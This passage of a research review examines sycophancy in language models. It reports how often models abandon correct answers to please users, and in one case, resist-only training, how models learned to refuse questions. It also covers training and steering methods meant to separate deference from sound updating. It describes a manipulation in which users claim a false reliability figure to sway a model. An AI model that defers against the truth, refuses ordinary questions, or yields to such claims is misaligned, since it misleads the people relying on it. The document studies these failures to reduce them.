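If sycophancy is a form of updating, models that defer less to users should also update less on other sources. To test this, Shapira and colleagues presented models with claims that contradicted their earlier answers. Half the questions were ones the model had answered correctly, paired with a claim for a wrong option, and half were ones it had answered wrongly, paired with a claim for the right option. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. By the usual measure, Opus 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also did not adopt most of the suggestions from credible sources.

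Confidence alone could produce this pattern. A model that is 97% sure of its answer should keep it when a source with 90% accuracy disagrees, and should certainly keep it when a user guesses. If Opus 5 is more confident in its answers than Sonnet 5, it will resist both kinds of claim more, whether or not the two kinds influence it through the same mechanism.

Differences in confidence between models can't explain a change within one model, so Shapira and colleagues also compared each model with itself. They added system prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user, and on two open models they also tried activation steering. With these measures, models adopted both users' and sources' claims less often, and the two drops were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

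This comparison leaves some doubt. A correlation shows that two drops grow and shrink together, but not that they are equally large. Unlike tool results, the professor's or textbook's answer also appeared in the user's message, so a model told to question the user's claims could reasonably question that answer too. Some of the measures also made the models perform worse overall. One prompt reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B gave in to users from 57.4% to 21.8%, but lowered its accuracy on the MMLU exam from 57.0% to 35.9%.

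### Removing 1,000 weights

A more direct test is to disable the parts of a model that produce sycophancy and see whether updating suffers. Shapira and colleagues did this with individual *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. If $\ell$ is the loss on a response, which is higher when the response is less likely, then setting a weight $w$ to zero changes the loss by roughly

$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}.$$

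For a weight of 0.02 with a gradient of −5, the predicted change is +0.1, so removing the weight should make the response less likely. The researchers averaged this quantity over 512 sycophantic responses to find the weights that most supported those responses. They used 512 ordinary responses to find weights that mattered for other tasks, excluded those weights, and set the 1,000 best remaining candidates to zero. None of these examples contained a claim from an outside source or a correct suggestion.

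On new questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 29.4% of the time, down from 51.3%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location made almost no difference. The models lost less than four points on every general benchmark. They could still learn made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not lost the general ability to use context.

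However, they responded less to reliable sources. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds of the option it named, before and after the removal. A shift of 5.59 would raise an option's probability from 1% to 73%, and a shift of 3.63 would raise it from 1% to 28%.

| Claim | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| User names a wrong option | 5.59 → 3.63 (−35%) | 16.37 → 9.42 (−42%) |
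| User names the right option | 5.91 → 2.95 (−50%) | 19.06 → 13.29 (−30%) |
| Reliable source names a wrong option | 6.49 → 3.88 (−40%) | 24.97 → 15.91 (−36%) |
| Reliable source names the right option | 6.14 → 2.86 (−53%) | 24.86 → 18.72 (−25%) |

In Llama, the intervention caused reliable corrections to lose more of their influence than users' wrong guesses did. It was partly selective in Qwen, where wrong guesses lost more of their influence than reliable corrections did, but the corrections still lost a quarter of theirs.

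The researchers then reversed the procedure and selected 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources. Of these, 38.8% in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen were also among the weights selected for sycophancy. Repeating the sycophancy selection with fresh examples reproduced 84.7% of the original weights in Llama and 69.9% in Qwen, while a selection based on factual recall shared only about 1%. The overlap between sycophancy and updating is far larger than the overlap with factual recall, but less than half the overlap between the two sycophancy selections.

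Some of the weakened updating may have a simpler cause. The recall questions had no answer options, so the control can't exclude weights that help a model switch between listed options for any reason. The researchers also didn't include useful updating among the behaviours they protected, so they showed only that it weakens when nobody tries to preserve it. A natural next experiment would add corrections from reliable sources to the protected set.

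### Training for resistance, for updating and for both

Ma and colleagues measured the trade-off in training, using the same kinds of follow-up messages as in their test of untrained models. They used four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (facts about obscure subjects), EX-FEVER (statements to judge true or false) and AQuA (algebra problems with five options). A model's *yielding* rate is the share of its right answers that it abandons under pressure, and its *updating* rate is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects after a note.

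Each of the four models was trained with DPO in three ways. In resistance training, the preferred response kept a right answer under pressure. In updating training, the preferred response corrected a wrong answer after a note. Joint training combined the two sets of pairs. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell shows three changes in percentage points: yielding, updating on a neutral note, and updating on the user's version of the note. A good result has a negative first number and two positive ones.

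| Dataset | Resistance training | Updating training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 / +0.1 / −3.0 | +20.7 / +7.8 / +7.7 | −20.8 / +11.9 / +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 / +9.6 / +11.3 | −26.4 / +11.5 / +18.8 | −46.9 / +13.5 / +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 / −53.7 / −48.9 | +4.2 / −12.5 / +9.1 | −26.4 / +0.9 / +9.7 |
| AQuA | −25.9 / −18.3 / −53.2 | +11.7 / +15.0 / −3.0 | +11.1 / +7.3 / −0.2 |

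The most extreme case is EX-FEVER, where resistance training reduced yielding by 32.9 percentage points and updating by 48.9 to 53.7. EX-FEVER has only two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer always makes it right. Before training, Llama abandoned 91% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 80% of its wrong ones after a neutral note. A model that reversed its answer after any follow-up message would score 100% on both. Some of the lost updating was therefore probably indiscriminate reversal, which is not worth preserving. Giving the model notes on questions it had already answered correctly would have shown how much of the loss was of this kind.

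*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) avoids this problem by using test questions on which the model's original answer, the user's suggestion and the answer in the supplied text are all different. The model's answer then shows whether it kept its original answer, followed the user or updated on the text.

The AQuA result is better evidence of damage. With five options, a model that switched answers at random would correct only a quarter of its errors. Before resistance training, Llama corrected nearly 80% after reading a worked solution. Training reduced that by 18 points when the solution came as a reference note and by 53 points when the user presented it as an opinion. The user's version and the pressure message both began with "I think", so the model may have learned to resist messages that open this way, whatever they contain.

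On PopQA, where the model has to take the answer from the note, resistance training reduced Llama's yielding by 42 points and improved its updating. The trade-off therefore doesn't always occur, even within one model. On the same dataset, Gemma-3-4B's yielding fell by a similar amount, but its use of the user's notes also fell, by 15.7 points.

Across all four models, resistance training achieved its aim in 12 of 16 model-dataset combinations, but updating got worse in 9 of those 12. Updating training achieved its aim in 13, but yielding got worse in 7. Joint training left a trade-off in 7 of the 16: one for Llama-3.1, two for Llama-3.2, one for Gemma and three for Qwen3. In the other nine, yielding fell and both updating rates rose.

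The count of seven includes very small losses. Gemma's one trade-off was on EX-FEVER, where yielding fell by 15.4 points and updating on a neutral note fell by 0.5. Llama-3.1's trade-off was more serious because joint training on AQuA increased its yielding by 11.1 points. On EX-FEVER, however, joint training kept most of Llama's gain in resistance and eliminated the loss in updating.

This success may be shallower than it looks. Every note was correct, and notes and pressure had different fixed wordings, so a model could do well by trusting anything labelled as a reference. Training on sources that differ in reliability is meant to prevent this.

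Qwen3-8B instead yielded more after resistance training, by 4.5 to 17.4 points across all four datasets. Ma and colleagues note that Qwen3 seldom yielded before training, which left little room for improvement. SFT on the same preferred responses reduced yielding on three of the four datasets, so DPO was at least partly responsible for the increase. DPO had also made Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already resistant, more sycophantic.

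The training pairs may have contributed to the weaker updating. For every model, the number of resistance pairs almost exactly matches the number of right answers the model had already kept under pressure (336 for Llama-3.1 and about 1,000 for Qwen3). The pairs therefore seem to come from questions the model had handled well rather than from its failures.

### Shared neurons, heads and directions

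To find out why the two behaviours move together, Ma and colleagues looked for the parts of each model that produce them. They used *attribution patching*, which multiplies how much a part's activation changes after the follow-up message by how strongly that activation affects the choice between the right and wrong answers. The product estimates the part's influence. They ranked all the neurons (the hidden units of the MLPs) and attention heads by this estimate, once for pressure and once for notes.

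On TruthfulQA, the two rankings shared 32 to 45 of their top 50 neurons and 26 to 35 of their top 50 heads, depending on the model. Two random sets of 50 neurons would share almost none. The researchers also calculated the average shift in activations that each kind of message caused. The cosine similarity between the two shifts ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across all models and datasets.

Both measurements compare a conversation with a follow-up message to one without. Any follow-up, even "Please answer again", would change the activations, and this common change would appear in both shifts. If it made up 60% of the squared length of each shift and the rest were unrelated, the cosine would be 0.6, a typical value in these results. Neurons that help write out the final answer would also rank highly, whatever caused the answer to change. In three of the four models, the top neurons were most concentrated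 in the last layer. Using a neutral follow-up message as the baseline would separate these effects from anything specific to deference.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the parts of a model that retrieve an answer from the parts that carry the user's opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion begins to affect the last token of the prompt around layer 12, while the model starts retrieving its answer at layer 17. Disabling a small set of early attention heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely lowered accuracy on plain questions. In two other models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

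When the user described an answer without naming it, mostly the same early heads were involved, with 8 of the top 10 in common. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", just 4 of the top 10 were the same, and some of the others appeared to suppress the original answer. So deference seems to have more than one mechanism, and a fix for deference to stated opinions may not work when the user only expresses doubt.

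It is unclear whether disabling the opinion heads would also block useful information. Chen and colleagues did not test expert claims or reference notes, and plain questions give a model nothing to update on. Heads that recognise an answer from a description might well pass on an answer from a note too.

### Steering against sycophancy

A developer can try to exploit any difference between the two behaviours by steering the model while it answers, without further training. Ma and colleagues estimated a yielding direction $v_y$ and an updating direction $v_u$, then removed from each the part that lay along the other. For yielding this gives

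$$v_y^{\perp} = v_y - \frac{v_y \cdot v_u}{v_u \cdot v_u}\,v_u.$$

The two corrected directions should interfere less with each other. In a sweep of 36 settings on TruthfulQA, both updating rates rose without an increase in yielding in 10 settings with the corrected directions, compared with 5 with the uncorrected ones. This is weak evidence because the test had only 120 questions and a one-question gain counted as a rise. The best result for Gemma used the uncorrected directions. It reduced yielding by 10.3 points (four questions) and raised the updating rates by 6.2 points (five questions) and 9.9 points (eight questions).

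Cruder steering can make a model contrarian. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) took Llama-3-8B's average activations when it disagreed with a user, subtracted its average activations when it agreed, and added the difference to the model's activations as it answered. On topics where the model would agree with either side, such as whether cats or dogs are better, agreement fell by 89%. Agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14% from a similar starting level. A test with only false statements would have missed this, because the model already rejected almost all of them.

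In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two larger models towards roles such as a sceptic or a judge. This achieved 68% and 98% of the effect of a direction built to reduce sycophancy. To check for contrarianism, they gave the steered Qwen 3 32B eight true and eight false claims, and with the sceptic and judge directions it stated the correct fact all 16 times. That is reassuring, but the sample is small, and the model already knew the answers, so the check didn't test whether it would update on new evidence. Random directions also reduced sycophancy in Qwen, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

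Steering doesn't always work, either. Shapira and colleagues' steering vector reduced Llama's yielding only from 57.4% to 55.0%, while its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 62.4% to 21.6%. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports no usable direction in the models it examined.

### Whether the two behaviours can come apart

There is fairly strong evidence that deference and updating share some parts. The pruning experiment is the strongest evidence, because the researchers changed the model and observed the effect, with controls for general damage. The overlapping neurons and aligned directions are weaker evidence, since any follow-up message might produce them. The two behaviours may still be separable. More than 60% of the weights selected for sycophancy were not selected for reliable sources, and joint training improved both behaviours in most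 cases.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate. Agreement was sycophantic if a model endorsed a user's false claim and genuine if it endorsed a true one, on questions it could answer unaided. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the cosine was about 0.07. Adding the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 points on average across layers and the other behaviours by no more than 1.0.

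The steering result is less decisive than it appears from these numbers, because the model already agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones before steering. If a single mechanism controlled agreement, strengthening it could only increase agreement with false claims and weakening it could only reduce agreement with true ones, so it would look like two mechanisms. The near-zero cosine doesn't have this problem. Steering was also selective on a harder dataset, where the model initially agreed with misinformation in about half its responses, though the effects were less clear-cut.

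Genuine agreement can occur without updating. When a user says that 18 − 12 = 6, a model can agree because it already knows the answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues show that a model can represent claims it knows to be true differently from claims it knows to be false. When the model doesn't know the answer, it is harder to separate a reliable correction from an unsupported guess, because the two differ only in how well they are supported.

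Models also differ in how well they manage this. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) finds that accuracy, resistance to wrong suggestions and selective updating don't rise together. Qwen3-4B had a positive selectivity score and Gemma3-4B a negative one. GPT-4o had the highest selective-updating score of the models compared, but its accuracy was 83.3%, below Gemini 2.5 Flash's 95.3%. Lee found that even within a single model, the apparent strength of the trade-off depends on how much the model may write before answering.

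## Preference training on when to change an answer and when to keep it

If a model can update its answers without also being deferential, its training has to distinguish the two. In preference training, the labels have to make this distinction, because the model can only learn distinctions that decide which response is preferred. In Ma and colleagues' joint training, the preferred response changed the answer after a reference note and kept it after bare pressure, which only partly removed the trade-off. Two other methods use more informative labels. One prefers whichever reply leads a debate to the right answer, and the other prefers changing an answer only if the source is reliable enough.

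### Turning debates into preference pairs

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduces the first method, Persuasion-Balanced Training (PBT). PBT's training data comes from debates between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on trivia questions with known answers.

1. Both models answer the question independently. A model that saw the other's answer first would usually adopt it, and there would be nothing to debate.
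2. They then take turns. A model trying to persuade writes three replies, one based on logic, one on emotion and one on its own credibility. A model on the receiving end writes two, one under the instruction never to change its answer and one under the instruction that its partner is always right. Each reply starts a new branch, so the debate grows into a tree.
3. A branch ends when the two models agree, or after four turns.
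4. A program scores each reply by whether its answer is correct and by how many correct answers follow it.
5. The program compares replies to the same turn. If two such *siblings* give different answers and have different scores, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred reply in a training pair.
6. Examples of resisting outnumber examples of accepting, so the researchers discard the surplus.
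7. The model in training first learns to reproduce the preferred replies (SFT), then trains on the pairs with DPO.

The score of a reply $y$ is

$$s(y) = \mathrm{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in c(y)} s(y'),$$

where $\mathrm{correct}(y)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and $c(y)$ is the set of replies that directly follow $y$.

Suppose the first model has answered tungsten to the melting-point question, the second has answered platinum, and each turn has only two replies. If the first model switches to platinum, the models agree, the branch ends and the reply scores 0. If it keeps tungsten, the reply scores one point, and the second model then has two replies of its own. One accepts tungsten and adds a point, and the other repeats platinum and adds none. Keeping tungsten therefore scores $1 + 1 + 0 = 2$ and becomes the preferred reply.

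Because later turns count, a reply that only says "I disagree" can win a pair if the right answer follows. But the formula can also reward the first model for keeping a wrong answer. If the model accepts tungsten, its reply earns one point and the branch ends. If it insists on platinum, its reply earns nothing itself, but the partner may then argue for tungsten in all three styles, which adds three points. The reply that keeps the wrong answer would then win, 3 to 1. Continuing to credit an agreed answer for the remaining turns would fix this.

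DPO then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

for each pair, where $x$ is the debate so far, $y^w$ the preferred reply and $y^l$ the other one. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, $\pi_0$ is the same model just before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the pairs count. The bracket compares how much more likely each reply has become. If the preferred reply is now twice as likely as at the start and the other half as likely, the bracket is $\log 4 = 1.39$, and the loss is lower than when training began.

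### What happens without the balance

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained models on only the resisting pairs or only the accepting pairs. They tested all versions on new debates produced by the same procedure. In half of these debates, the model's earlier answer was right and its partner argued for a wrong one; in the other half, the reverse was true. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B as percentages averaged over three runs. The fourth column shows how often the model adopted a false claim after an opponent argued for it over several rounds, and the last shows accuracy on trivia questions before and after a user asks "Are you sure?".

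| Training | Keeps a right answer | Corrects a wrong answer | Adopts misinformation | Before / after "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 60.8 | 73.1 / 40.1 |
| Accepting pairs only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 85.8 | 65.2 / 55.7 |
| Resisting pairs only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 15.1 | 43.9 / 43.5 |
| Balanced (PBT) | 80.4 | 68.7 | 22.7 | 73.2 / 73.4 |

Resist-only training lowers the share of wrong answers the model corrects from 61.5% to 13.7%. The misinformation and "Are you sure?" tests alone don't show this problem, because the model adopts the fewest false claims and loses almost no accuracy when challenged.

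A tendency to keep its answers doesn't fully explain that model's scores, though. A model that never changed its answers would keep 100% of its right ones, but this one kept only 50.7%, fewer than before training. In some runs it had learned to refuse to answer questions, which explains both this drop and its accuracy of only 43.9% before anyone challenged it. The trade-off is clearer in the smaller models. In Mistral-7B, resist-only training raised the share of right answers kept from 25.3% to 64.7% but cut the share of wrong answers corrected from 65.6% to 22.4%. Llama-3.1-8B changed similarly.

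Balanced training increased both corrections and the share of right answers kept in the two Llama models. In Mistral, corrections fell from 65.6% to 59.2%, while the share of right answers kept doubled to 53.0%. The training pairs came from models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but they also helped the 70-billion-parameter model, whose overall accuracy on these debates rose from 58.0% to 74.6%.

PBT also made Llama-3.1-70B a better partner for an untrained 8B model. Without PBT, the team's accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the stronger model answered first, because the weaker model then gave the first counterargument, which often led the stronger model to abandon a right answer. After PBT, the stronger model's accuracy when it went first was only 2.1 points below its accuracy alone. PBT also made the order matter much less on yes/no questions that need several steps of common-sense reasoning,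 although all the training data were about trivia.

### Which answer the model finds more likely

To find out what makes a trained model change its answer, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the decisions of the 8B version. The inputs were the probabilities the language model assigned to its own answer and to its partner's, how varied its answers were over 20 samples, how confident each side sounded, and whether the partner was right. The statistical model predicted 96.4% of the decisions, and 95.9% when given only the two probabilities. The language model tends to switch when it assigns a high probability to its partner's answer and a low one to its own. How confident the partner sounds makes no significant difference.

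This fits the training data, in which partners use the same three styles of argument whether they are right or wrong. The style therefore does little to predict which reply will score higher. The plausibility of the two answers predicts this much better, because a model can often recognise a right answer that it failed to produce.

It is unclear how much the analysis explains, because the paper does not make clear whether the probabilities were measured with the debate in the prompt. If they were, they already include the effect of the partner's argument, and it is unsurprising that a model ends up giving the answer to which it now assigns the highest probability.

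If the model does go by its own sense of plausibility, it can't correct an answer that is confidently wrong. Suppose it gives platinum 90% and tungsten 5%. Going by those probabilities alone, it will keep platinum no matter who suggests tungsten. But suppose the suggestion comes from a source that is right 99% of the time and whose errors fall evenly on the three wrong options. The odds are then $0.05 \times 0.99$ to $0.9 \times 0.01/3$, or about 16 to 1 in favour of tungsten.

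The opposite failure can also occur, when the model assigns a higher probability to a false claim than to the truth. This may have happened on TruthfulQA, whose questions are built around common misconceptions. After PBT, Mistral adopted the false claim on 55.2% of these questions, up from 31.1%, and Llama-3.1-8B on 44.8%, up from 32.8%. The 70B model, which can presumably answer more of the questions correctly, improved from 38.5% to 27.5%.

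### Labels that ignore reliability

A model that can't judge an answer by its content can still judge the source. Yang and Yeung (2026) argue in *Resist, Update, Reject* that the usual training pairs don't teach it to do this. These pairs prefer keeping an answer when the user merely insists and changing it when the user brings testimony or a rationale. Because the label depends on the form of the message, the prompts, labels and loss would all stay the same if half of the sources in the data were secretly unreliable.

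They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with three kinds of message, all asserting the answer the model had not given. The model should resist bare pressure, update on testimony from a source described as reliable, and reject testimony from a source described as right half the time. The last two use the same template and differ only in the stated reliability. Training combined a loss for resisting with a loss for updating,

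$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{resist}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{update}},$$

and the researchers varied the weight $w$. The table shows how often the model did the right thing.

| Weight on updating | Updates on reliable source | Rejects uninformative source | Resists pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
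| 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Untrained | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

Raising the weight increased updating from 0.00 to 0.97 and reduced rejection from 0.85 to 0.00. A model that ignored reliability and followed a fixed share $f$ of all testimony would score $f$ on updating and $1-f$ on rejection, for a total of 1. The trained models' totals range from 0.84 to 1.08, so these models come close to ignoring reliability. The untrained model's total is 1.19, so it could already distinguish the two sources to some extent, and training mostly removed that ability.

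The argument about labels shows only that training doesn't require the model to read the reliability figure. A model could still read it, and Yang and Yeung present the frontier between stubbornness and gullibility as an experimental finding, not a theorem. The objection applies only partly to PBT, because PBT's labels depend on which answer is correct, not on the form of the message. But its debates don't include information about how often the partner is right, so PBT can't teach a model to use that information either.

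### Training on a reliability threshold

Yang and Yeung built a benchmark in which the right action depends on how reliable the clues are. Each item has two possible answers and several independent clues with stated reliabilities. A clue that is right with probability $r_c$ adds $\log\frac{r_c}{1-r_c}$ to the log-odds of the answer it supports. If one clue with reliability 0.8 favours A and one with reliability 0.6 favours B, the odds on A are $4 / 1.5 = 2.67$, which is a probability of 0.73. This probability is the prior $p$ that an ideal reasoner would hold after reading the same clues as the model.

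A source then asserts the other answer and states that it is right with probability $r$. Changing the answer is correct only if $r > p$, the rule for two options and independent errors. The benchmark uses priors of about 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so the same source can call for different actions on different items. Take a source with $r = 0.75$:

- With $p = 0.7$, the current answer keeps a weight of $0.7 \times 0.25 = 0.175$ and the new one gets $0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.225$. The model should change its answer.
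- With $p = 0.8$, the weights are $0.2$ and $0.15$, and the model should keep it.

Learning that 0.75 means "change" or "keep" therefore isn't enough. The model has to compare the figure with the strength of its own evidence.

Yang and Yeung used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on this benchmark. They also included examples of bare pressure and of sources described in words as reliable or unreliable. They compared this method with several alternatives.

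| Method | Correct decisions | Does the model demand more reliability when its prior is stronger? |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.64 | no clear threshold |
| Rule stated in the prompt | 0.72 | partly, but erratically |
| SFT on the preferred responses | 0.50 | no |
| DPO (three runs) | 0.84 | yes |
| DPO, with "change" and "keep" examples from different items | 0.80 | yes |
| IPO (three runs) | 0.86 | yes |

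IPO, a related algorithm that trains toward a fixed margin between the two responses in a pair, did as well as DPO, so the result doesn't depend on one particular loss. On the familiar descriptions of reliable and unreliable sources, the DPO models updated and rejected correctly every time, which no setting of the weight had achieved. They resisted bare pressure about 74% of the time, up from 16%.

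It is less clear why SFT failed so badly on the same responses. One possible reason is that the two reports in a pair differ mainly in the answer. The text they share before it cancels out in the bracketed term of DPO's loss, so the model mainly learns whether to keep or change the answer. SFT spreads its loss over the whole report, including the formatting. The DPO training also contained an imitation term, so imitation wasn't harmful in itself. Preference training isn't reliably better than SFT at everything, since DPO made Ma and colleagues' Qwen3-8B yield more to pressure, while SFT mostly made it yield less.

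### How well the model follows the rule

An accuracy of 0.84 is less impressive than it sounds, because a model could score almost as high while ignoring its prior. If a test contains every combination of the four priors and the six training reliabilities (0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95) equally often, a model that changes its answer whenever the source is at least 90% reliable is right on 20 of the 24 combinations, or 83%. On the same test, a model that never changes its answer scores 58%, which is higher than the SFT model's score.

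The better evidence is that the model's threshold for changing its answer rose with its prior. Averaged over the three runs, the model began to change its answer more often than not at a stated reliability of about 0.75 when its prior was 0.6, and at about 0.89 when its prior was 0.9. A simple rule based only on the source's stated reliability would have produced the same threshold in both cases.

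Yang and Yeung report that the threshold is too conservative by about 0.1, but the end points suggest that the error shrinks as the prior rises. The threshold is 0.15 too high at a prior of 0.6 and almost exactly right at 0.9. It therefore rises by 0.14 over this range when it should rise by 0.30, so the model adjusts for its prior only about half as much as it should. In practice, the model mostly errs by keeping answers when it has the least reason to keep them.

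The model also uses stated reliabilities inconsistently. On reliabilities that were not in training (0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85), 66% of its decisions were correct. This is weak evidence of generalisation, because a model that never changed its answer would score 62.5% with equal proportions of each combination. It handled percentages well, with 81% correct after training only on decimals. But when the prompt described a source as having been correct on about 3 of 4 comparable cases, accuracy fell to 43%.

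The same recipe did better in other checks. It scored 0.86 on a newly generated test set and averaged 0.87 over three runs on Llama-3.1-8B, though one of those runs reached only 0.74. With too many "keep" examples, Llama kept answers it should have changed, so balance matters here as it does in PBT.

### Taking the source's word for it

The trained model relies too readily on a source's stated reliability, which may be wrong. Yang and Yeung first tested the model with accuracy figures that contradicted a source's status. When a senior expert had an audited accuracy of 50%, the model rightly kept its answer 85% of the time, compared with 44% before training. In the reverse case, it too seldom followed an anonymous commenter with an audited accuracy of 90%.

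In those prompts, the audited figure was part of the source's message. In a further test, an independent audit gave one figure and the source then claimed another, chosen to mislead. The model should follow the audit. The untrained model's decisions agreed with the audit 46% of the time, and the trained model's only 25%. Putting the audit last raised agreement to 56%, but the model's decisions then hardly depended on reliability.

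This is a serious weakness in a method meant to resist manipulation. If "I believe the answer is B" no longer works, a user can write "I am right 95% of the time, and the answer is B". Yang and Yeung suggest adding training examples in which audits and claims conflict. The model might then learn to prefer the audit, but it would still depend on someone supplying one, and most real sources come without any figure.

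### Plausible answers and reliable sources

PBT teaches a model to consider what a source claims, and Yang and Yeung's method teaches it to consider who is making the claim. A sound decision generally needs both. Comparing the source's reliability $r$ with the model's confidence $p$ in its current answer is enough only when there are two options, because the plausibility of the new answer is then $1-p$.

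Suppose the model gives platinum 60%, tungsten 30%, and iron and titanium 5% each. A source that is right 70% of the time, and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong options, then suggests an answer other than platinum. Platinum's weight becomes $0.6 \times 0.3/3 = 0.06$, and the suggested answer's weight becomes its original probability times 0.7. If the source suggests tungsten, its weight is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, so tungsten is now more likely than platinum. If the source suggests iron, its weight is only $0.05 \times 0.7 = 0.035$, so platinum is still more likely.

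| The source suggests | Comparing the two answers' probabilities | Comparing $r$ with $p$ | Using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten | keep platinum | change | change |
| Iron | keep platinum | change | keep platinum |

Each shortcut fails in one of the two cases. With the first, the model ignores a plausible suggestion from a fairly good source, and with the second, it accepts an implausible suggestion because the source is fairly good.

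The two methods also fail in different circumstances. A model trained with PBT is probably hardest to correct when it is confidently wrong, which is when a correction would help most. A model trained on stated reliability can accept an answer it finds unlikely, but anyone can exploit it by claiming a high enough reliability. Combining the two methods seems a natural step. The PBT debates could state each partner's past accuracy, and vary it, so that the model could not predict the preferred reply from the answer's plausibility or the source's quality alone.

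### Selectivity in deployed assistants

No published test has applied either method to a commercial assistant, but one benchmark measures the behaviour they aim for. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) put 600 four-option questions to seven widely used assistants. If an assistant answered correctly, the follow-up message expressed doubt, cited an authority who disagreed, or suggested a wrong option. If it answered wrongly, the message suggested the right option. *Correction selectivity* is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after a correct suggestion minus the share of right answers that it gives up after a wrong suggestion.

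*Wavering Oracles* reanalyses Sinha's released logs and adds three small models. The table shows six of the ten models. All figures are percentages except selectivity, which is in points. The last column is the share of all trials in which the model was right at first and stayed right under all three kinds of pressure.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Gives up right answer after wrong suggestion | Corrects wrong answer after correct suggestion | Selectivity | Right throughout |
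|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 8.3 | 79.9 | 71.6 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.9 | 19.4 | 82.2 | 62.8 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.3 | 4.7 | 59.0 | 54.3 | 81.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.9 | 47.6 | 99.8 | 52.2 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.1 | 3.9 | 31.6 | 27.7 | 29.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 68.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

SmolLM3-3B adopts whatever the user suggests, so it corrects every error but is completely unselective. It is the extreme case of Sinha's conclusion that a model can readily change its answers without being selective. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku are almost equally selective but behave very differently.

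GPT-4o-mini was correct throughout in only 29.8% of trials, even though the middle columns suggest that it rarely changes its answers. It must have changed about 62% of its correct answers under at least one kind of pressure. Wrong suggestions overturned at most 3.9% of them, so messages expressing doubt or citing authority overturned at least 58%. The selectivity score excludes those two messages, so it leaves out nearly all of these losses.

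The score also compares different questions, so, like Gupta and colleagues' ratios, it can overrate a model that follows suggestions whenever it is unsure. Sinha's authorities are always wrong because they appear only when the model's answer is correct, so a model that properly trusts a textbook more than a user loses marks for it. Testing Yang and Yeung's kind of selectivity would require authorities that are sometimes right, with some indication of how often.

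*FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, adds that SycoBench-600's items are largely single-turn, so pressure can't build up. SycoBench-600 also has no condition in which the model answers again without pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) includes one and finds that in some arithmetic tasks Claude Haiku 4.5 changes up to 26% of its answers when nobody has objected. Without that control, a benchmark would count such changes as caving or as correction.

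The assistants in Sinha's study are now old. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), four newer ones confirmed a student's correct engineering solution more than 90% of the time even though the student insisted it was wrong, including GPT-6 Astra (96.5%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (92.5%). These cases test only whether a model resists a mistaken objection, so a model that approved every solution would score 100%.

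Huang and Zhang measured how often a user's objection made models give up wrong answers and right ones on arithmetic problems that require tracking a counter through many steps. They subtracted the changes that occur without pressure. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually worked through the steps again, and it gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without recalculating, and it gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", Haiku gave up wrong answers 17.5 points more often than right ones.

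## Reasoning before answering as a defence against cues

In Huang and Zhang's tests, the model that usually recalculated after an objection was also more selective about changing its answer, so checking an answer may help more than a general reluctance to change it. A developer can encourage checking by telling the model to ignore irrelevant material, having it rewrite the prompt without that material, letting it reason before answering, or training the reasoning itself.

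### Telling the model to ignore the cue

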